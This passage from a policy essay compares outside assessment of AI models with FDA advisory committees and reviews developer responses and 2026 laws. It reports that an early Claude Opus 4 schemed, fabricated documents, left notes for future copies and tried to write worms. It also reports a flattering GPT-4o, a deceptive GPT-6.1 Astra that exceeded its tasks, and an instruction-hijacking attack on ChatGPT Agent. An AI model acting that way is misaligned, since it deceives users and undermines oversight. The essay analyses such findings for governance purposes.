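| AISI | If the developer agrees | Test findings | AISI |
| METR at Anthropic | Continuing, similar to an employee's | Assessments of risk | METR, after any redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | On site, within an agreed scope | Assessments of alignment, safeguards and monitoring | The assessors, after any redactions or delay |

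METR's team at Anthropic has access to information comparable to that of a clinical trial's data monitoring committee. In a clinical trial, however, an ethics committee can suspend the trial if the sponsor ignores a warning, and there is no equivalent body for METR's team.

### Advice against deploying Claude Opus 4

The clearest public case of an outside assessor advising against deployment is from 2025. Anthropic had given Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4, which Apollo tested in situations where deceiving people would help the model reach a goal. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, publicly or internally. Anthropic published the advice in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). A system card is a developer's description of a model and the tests run on it.

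According to Apollo, the model fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating computer worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and many of its scenarios were extreme.

Anthropic responded that a flaw had made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that later training had largely fixed this. The company released a later version in May 2025, relying on its own tests of that version.

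This was external advice and an explicit recommendation, so it is the nearest AI equivalent to a negative vote by an FDA committee. Anthropic did not clearly override it, because it changed the model before releasing it, much as a drug company may come back with a new trial after a negative vote. But the FDA judges whether a drug company's new data answer the objection, whereas Anthropic, which wanted to release the model, made that judgement itself.

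Anthropic published advice that embarrassed it. This counts in its favour, but the case is public because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic followed the other half of the advice, which concerned use inside the company.

### Two warnings from inside OpenAI

The other well-known cases concern internal warnings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

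*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured excessive flattery, but some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Managers weighed these impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

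OpenAI's account mentions misgivings among the testers but no recommendation to delay. The testers hadn't identified flattery as the problem either, so the company was weighing precise measurements that supported launching against a vague feeling that something was wrong. Many organisations would have made the same choice. OpenAI said that in future it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative.

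In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. It had planned to release the model in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and said that month that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

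The public accounts describe internal test results and mention no outside recommendation. They don't show whether OpenAI's safety staff advised against release and the leadership agreed, or whether failing the tests automatically blocked it.

The two cases suggest that a company is more likely to act on a warning when it has measured the problem and set a standard beforehand. OpenAI could point to a failed test in September 2026, which nobody could do in April 2025. But the problems also differed in seriousness. The later decision came after the Hugging Face breach, when releasing a model that exceeded its instructions would have been much harder to defend. The delay was also short, since a replacement was ready within about two months. Two cases from one company are not enough to separate these explanations.

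### Findings that led to repairs

There is no well-documented case of CAISI or AISI advising a company not to release a model. Developers have instead described fixing weaknesses that the two bodies found.

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the most detailed example. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a web browser on someone's behalf. An attacker who combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI's instructions could take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to changes.

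Anthropic published a similar account the same month. The two government bodies had tested the filters that stop its models from helping with dangerous weapons. One attack they found led the company to restructure part of its defences, because fixing that weakness alone would not have been enough.

The developers acted on the outside assessors' findings. If each report of a flaw counted as advice to fix it, the agreement rate would probably be high. But the advice was easy to accept, because a company that repairs a security flaw in a day loses almost nothing and improves its product, whereas one that postpones a release gives up revenue. Both accounts also come from the companies, which had good reason to describe the cooperation as successful.

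### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Assessors learn a lot from a company's employees, who know which tests went badly and which documents to ask for. A dispute at OpenAI therefore has some importance for assessors. It began on 9 October 2026, when the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides.

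OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

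The two accounts may describe some of the same conduct. An employee who gives an outside assessor useful information about a model could also be breaking a confidentiality rule, depending on what the company had authorised. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified.

Whether or not the three broke the rules, their dismissals could affect outside assessment, because employees who believe that a misjudged conversation with METR could cost them their jobs will probably volunteer less. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors, published about five weeks later, include a section on discussions with employees. METR is one of the four assessors, so its work at OpenAI may show whether staff feel able to talk.

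### Why no agreement rate exists

Daval and colleagues could calculate an agreement rate for the FDA because they had a full list of meetings, the recorded votes and the agency's later actions, but nobody has equivalent data for AI.

The first obstacle is that assessors rarely make an explicit recommendation. OpenAI describes the work it commissions from outside laboratories as open-ended testing that leads to a "claim or assessment" about a model's abilities. Apollo Research presents its contributions to developers' system cards in the same way. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its *Scheming research* sets out what Apollo assessed and its key findings. Converting findings into votes would take a lot of guesswork. In 2025, for example, METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of the ways it had examined, and OpenAI released the model. Counting METR's judgment as advice to release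 would add a case of agreement, although METR had not been asked to vote on the release and had looked at only some of the risks.

Even for the three clearest warnings, the share that developers followed could be almost any figure, depending on the rules for counting. In the table, the GPT-4o testers' misgivings count as advice not to release the update. A researcher could judge the outcome by what happened to the exact version the advisers tested, or by whether the company later released a model under the same name.

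| Warnings counted | Outcome judged by | Developer followed the advice |
|---|---|---:|
| Explicit outside advice only (Claude Opus 4) | Version tested | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Explicit outside advice only (Claude Opus 4) | Model name | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| All three | Version tested | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| All three | Model name | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The first row assumes that Anthropic didn't deploy the early version internally. Choosing between the two ways of judging the outcome is like deciding when to check what the FDA did after a negative vote, but the choice matters more here. A drug's active ingredient stays the same between a rejection and a later approval, while a developer may retrain a model several times in a few weeks. As assessors gain access earlier in development, more of their advice will concern versions that no company intended to release.

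Nobody outside the companies has a full list of assessments. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, and that it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decided which findings were relevant. The public record of government assessments has probably become even less complete since then, because CAISI has stopped publishing and the new federal review relies on a classified test.

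In October 2026 Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Such reports could reveal harm that an assessor had warned about, but they won't include cases where a developer followed a warning and nothing happened.

The last problem is that most of what is known comes from the developers. Suppose assessors advised against 20 releases and developers followed the advice in ten cases. If the developers publicised eight of those ten cases, but only two of the ten in which they rejected the advice, the public record would show a rate of 80% instead of the true 50%. Leaks and resignations could bias the record the other way, because conflict attracts journalists. With so few cases, and no way to tell how each one became public, readers cannot know whether the record overstates or understates the true rate.

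## Whether the FDA record carries over to AI developers

Decision-makers often follow expert advice even when it isn't binding. The FDA seldom approves a new drug within a year of a negative advisory committee vote, and Austrian health officials followed almost all the negative recommendations they received. Supporters of non-binding assessment can argue that AI developers would behave similarly if experts published clear warnings about their models. A developer that ignored a warning might lose customers, and people harmed by the model could use the warning in court. An advisory system is also quicker to set up than a licensing system, and an adviser's mistakes do less damage than a regulator's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency on the similar ground that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

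This argument's weakness is that the FDA judges other companies' drugs, whereas an AI developer would be judging its own product. The FDA's record carries over only if a developer would respond to expert advice about its own product as a regulator does to advice about somebody else's.

### Seven differences between the FDA and an AI developer

| Feature | FDA | AI developer | Likely effect on how often a developer follows negative advice, compared with the FDA |
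|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Patients, while officials risk blame | Users and strangers, while the developer pays part | Lower |
| Commercial stake | None | Revenue from the model | Lower |
| Competition | No rival agency | Rivals may release first | Lower |
| Public vote | Usual, on a set question | Rare | Probably lower |
| Legal power behind the advice | The FDA can keep the drug off the market | None in the United States | Lower |
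| Repeated dealings | Drug companies need the FDA's next approval | Assessors need the developer's next invitation | Lower for private assessors, perhaps higher for governments |
| Undoing a release | Possible but often slow | Quick for hosted models, impossible for downloaded ones | Lower for hosted models, unclear for the rest |

Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $5 billion to its developer, and an assessor finds a 2% chance that the model will cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion. But if the developer is worth $200 billion, its own expected loss is only $4 billion, so releasing the model is still profitable on average. Executives may hold it back anyway, out of conscience or fear for their own safety. FDA officials don't pay for the harm a drug causes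 either, but they have no share of the profits from approving it.

The money a company loses by delaying a product depends partly on its rivals. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, partly because of patents. A patent also stops competitors from selling the same molecule while its owner deals with an objection. AI models have no comparable protection, so a rival may release something as good during a delay. The developer may also reason that holding back achieves little if a rival will soon create the same danger. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of this pressure, which advice to a single developer leaves in place.

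A public vote probably makes advice harder to set aside, though nobody has shown that the FDA's votes themselves change its decisions. AI assessors mostly publish findings without a recommendation, so a developer can present almost any release as consistent with those findings. A report from a single assessor also has no vote count, so readers can't tell whether other experts would agree.

The legal difference is probably the most important. Carpenter and Ezell define "approval regulation" as a system in which a regulator makes companies test a product and then uses the results to decide whether they may go ahead. The regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would, so companies test more and follow the regulator's methods more closely. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly argues that a company has a strong reason to comply when it can't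 enter the market without approval, whereas a large technology firm can treat fines as a business expense. The FDA doesn't have to follow its committees' advice, but when it does, its veto forces the drug company to comply.

Drug companies also behave well because they will need the FDA again. Carpenter and Ezell argue that even a profitable firm depends on future approvals, and that a good reputation with the regulator can make approval faster and more likely. In AI, the assessor often depends on the developer instead. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, although a version of that model had taken part in the incident. An assessor that depends on a developer in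 this way has little leverage over it, though this doesn't show that METR softened its findings. A government that buys AI has more leverage, because the developer wants its business as well as its good opinion.

A developer that can withdraw a hosted model within days, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o, may prefer to release first and monitor the results. This is reasonable if the worst outcome is bad advice to some users, but much less so if one user could do irreversible damage in those days. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work). Following advice against release still leaves some risk. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf without much danger, but thieves could steal an unreleased model.

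Most of these differences suggest that developers would follow negative advice less often than the FDA does, although there is no basis for estimating how much less. The differences matter most when an assessor advises against a valuable release, and much less when it advises repairing a flaw. The quick repairs that followed CAISI's and AISI's findings therefore don't show what a developer would do if the same bodies asked it to wait six months.

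### The FDA as a model for AI regulation

Published comparisons of AI oversight with the FDA are mainly about its power to refuse approval and much less about its advisory committees. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an "FDA-like" regime that would weigh risks and benefits before large-scale deployment. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency?* collects other early proposals. Sam Altman wanted independent experts to audit whether models met stated safety thresholds. Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested a government licence for deploying a frontier model widely, and possibly for developing one. They cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

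In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued for FDA-style oversight of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. The report draws on the FDA's oversight of the life sciences, including its controls before a product reaches the market. Andrew Strait, then an associate director at the institute, concluded from broken voluntary commitments that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies", according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*.

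The AI Now Institute, an American research group, brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others to discuss the comparison. Its memo on the discussion, *FDA for AI* (2024), found that the FDA model suits particular applications of AI better than foundation models. Reviewers can weigh a drug's risks against its stated use, but a foundation model has thousands of possible uses. According to the memo, it would also be valuable to make companies keep better records, which regulators could use for enforcement after a release.

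Carpenter and Ezell give the most detailed comparison and doubt that the conditions for approval regulation exist yet. The FDA usually knows which molecule it is judging, who makes it and which trials the company has run. Reviewers also know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate their frequency from large samples. By contrast, developers and their customers can modify an AI model in ways that change its risks, and some of its possible harms have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and finding reliable indicators of catastrophic risk.

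Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation for AI. The FDA's powers developed over decades. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but Congress didn't require review before sale until the 1930s, or proof that a drug works until 1962. Voluntary AI assessment could be a similar early stage, in which governments learn what to measure. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a sufficiently severe disaster could happen before anyone had learned enough.

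Their paper also weakens the common objection that strict rules in one country drive companies elsewhere. Europe once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States, but it moved towards the American standard. The same may not happen with AI, because a developer abroad can serve American users over the internet and harm from its models can spread across borders.

#### The debate in 2026

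In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) accepted the cybersecurity concerns behind the idea as legitimate but opposed the requirement. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argued that compulsory vetting would add little security and would harm innovation and competition. The White House softened its position, and the order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary.

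The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, raised a different objection, that an AI equivalent of the FDA could punish companies the government dislikes. It considers the risk especially high for a product that people use to express themselves. The concern is credible because the FDA's use of committees has depended heavily on who was in charge. But a secret, voluntary review could also favour some companies over others, and outsiders would find this harder to detect.

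Others want something between an advisory body and a government licensing agency. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration might converge on something like FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. In September OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, and in October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*).

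The best argument for starting with non-binding advice is that the tests are poor. If assessors can't yet measure a danger reliably, giving them a veto would make their errors binding. But the same uncertainty makes their advice easier to reject, so advice alone may not be enough.

### Rules that would make advice harder to ignore

Governments could strengthen outside advice without creating an AI version of the FDA. But while assessment is voluntary, any rule that makes advice harder to reject also gives developers a reason not to ask for it. The fact that Meta did not consult the Oversight Board about fact-checking suggests this. Most of the rules below would therefore work better if the law also required an assessment.

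#### A clear recommendation, published in time

Assessors could answer a set question, such as whether the planned safeguards against a particular risk are good enough for release, with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". Outsiders could then count how often developers followed the answer. The main drawback is false confidence, because an assessor who tested only a model's hacking abilities can't judge its other risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that would hold up even against deception. A recommendation could state which level it is based on. The case for leaving recommendations out is that findings can serve governments and customers as well as developers, and that assessors may get better access if nobody expects them to say no.

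A warning is also more likely to influence the developer if people read it before the developer decides. The European Medicines Agency publishes its positive opinions before the final decision. Publishing early about an AI system could expose unrepaired flaws to attackers and product plans to rivals, but assessors could avoid much of this by publishing the recommendation and its main reasons without the technical details. The best reason to keep the advice private until launch is that some developers would still share less with an assessor who might publish before then.

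#### Reasons, delays and second reviews

A comply-or-explain rule would take little of a developer's staff time, but the company's lawyers might reduce the explanation for an override to a few safe phrases, since injured people could quote it in court. A heavy penalty for overriding could also make a developer follow bad advice. Meta's dealings with the Oversight Board suggest that the rule should set a deadline and require a definite answer, because a promise to assess feasibility can go unresolved for years. Opponents could fairly say that a published explanation may make a reckless release look respectable.

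A waiting period would give assessors time to finish and developers time to respond. If it applied to everyone, no company would fall behind a rival by waiting. The burden would depend on how often companies release models. With a separate 30-day wait for each one, a developer that finished a model every two months would have a model waiting for half the year. Users would wait longer for improvements, including better defences against hackers. Foreign developers outside the rule could use the time to catch up, and the developer could still run the model internally. These drawbacks are a reason to limit the wait to models with substantially new abilities.

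Anthropic judged for itself whether it had fixed what Apollo found in Claude Opus 4. A second review would address this problem, because the original assessor could test the new version for the same fault. The FDA makes its own check when a company reapplies, though it seldom asks a committee again. Promises to do the work after release are a poor substitute. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the drugs' makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research (31%).

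Second reviews would take up scarce expertise, though. The Next Web reports that METR's Hugging Face investigation took six days instead of the planned two, even with AI reading more than 70,000 messages. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the investigation's report, called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Developers also change models constantly, and if every change required another review, they might delay useful safety repairs. Reviewers could reduce the burden by testing only the fault that led to the negative advice, but they might miss new faults that the repair caused.

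#### A binding stop

The strongest rule would forbid release when a model crossed a set threshold, for example by giving effective help with a biological weapon despite its safeguards. Reviewers could then block a release over a few specified dangers, and the developer would still decide how to handle the others.

The rule's main drawback is false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 15% of the safe ones. The rule would stop nine dangerous models and about 149 safe ones, so about 94% of the stops would be mistakes. A flagged model would still have a 5.7% chance of being dangerous, so stopping it makes sense if the harm would be more than about 18 times the benefit of releasing it. A pandemic would easily exceed that threshold, but many software failures would not.

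Thresholds also give companies a reason to train models to score just below them, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that a model may behave better in tests than in use. Until tests improve, the case against a binding stop is strong for vaguely defined harms but weaker for a few extreme dangers that assessors can test directly.

### What the law requires in late 2026

None of the three main legal instruments requires a developer to follow an outside assessor's advice.

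| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developer discloses its approach and how far outside evaluators were involved |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure rules close to California's, with no compulsory audit |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025, voluntary | Signatories commit to outside evaluation, with exceptions |

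#### California

SB 53's strictest disclosure rules apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their approach to using third parties. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though a developer could apparently comply by reporting that none did.

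SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it gives an outside assessor's advice legal force only if the developer has committed to following it. If a developer promised in its framework to withhold any model that an assessor advised against, breaking that promise would violate the law. The developer could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

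An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Its supporters dropped the requirement in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency without independent verification lets companies misrepresent the evidence. Singer, Bateman and colleagues are more favourable in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They see SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later policy, but think California must strengthen its system of outside evaluation.

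On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which provides for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The state must certify the first organisations by 2028. From 2029 only registered auditors may check whether a company's internal controls meet state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

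#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally required yearly third-party audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The version they passed still banned developers from releasing any model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced the ban with a duty to report on the risk. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*).

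Illinois kept the audits in its law, which was signed on 6 July and will require annual third-party audits from 2028, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The auditors will check whether developers follow their own frameworks, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The centre also warns that nobody can audit vague promises, such as one developer's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input".

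Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, while other technology groups opposed it. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) argued that nobody yet has the infrastructure to carry out such audits credibly. NYU Stern replied that the delay until 2028 leaves time to build it and that the requirement will create demand for auditors.

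#### The European Union

The EU code gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable general-purpose models, it goes further than California or New York on outside assessment. *LawAI Research Notes II*, a memo comparing the code with the state bills, describes a "Model Report" that includes independent external evaluations of the model and independent reviews of its security. A signatory can skip the outside evaluator if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The signatory must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead, and the evaluator can't veto that decision.

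The AI Act itself backs expert advice with stronger powers. On 1 June 2026 the EU set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Next Web. If the panel warns that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, the European Commission can investigate. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. Its power to fine is scheduled to begin in August 2026. This is the closest of these arrangements to the FDA's, because the experts advise a public body that can act against the company. But the panel doesn't routinely review models before release, and the Commission, like the FDA, is free to reject its experts' advice.
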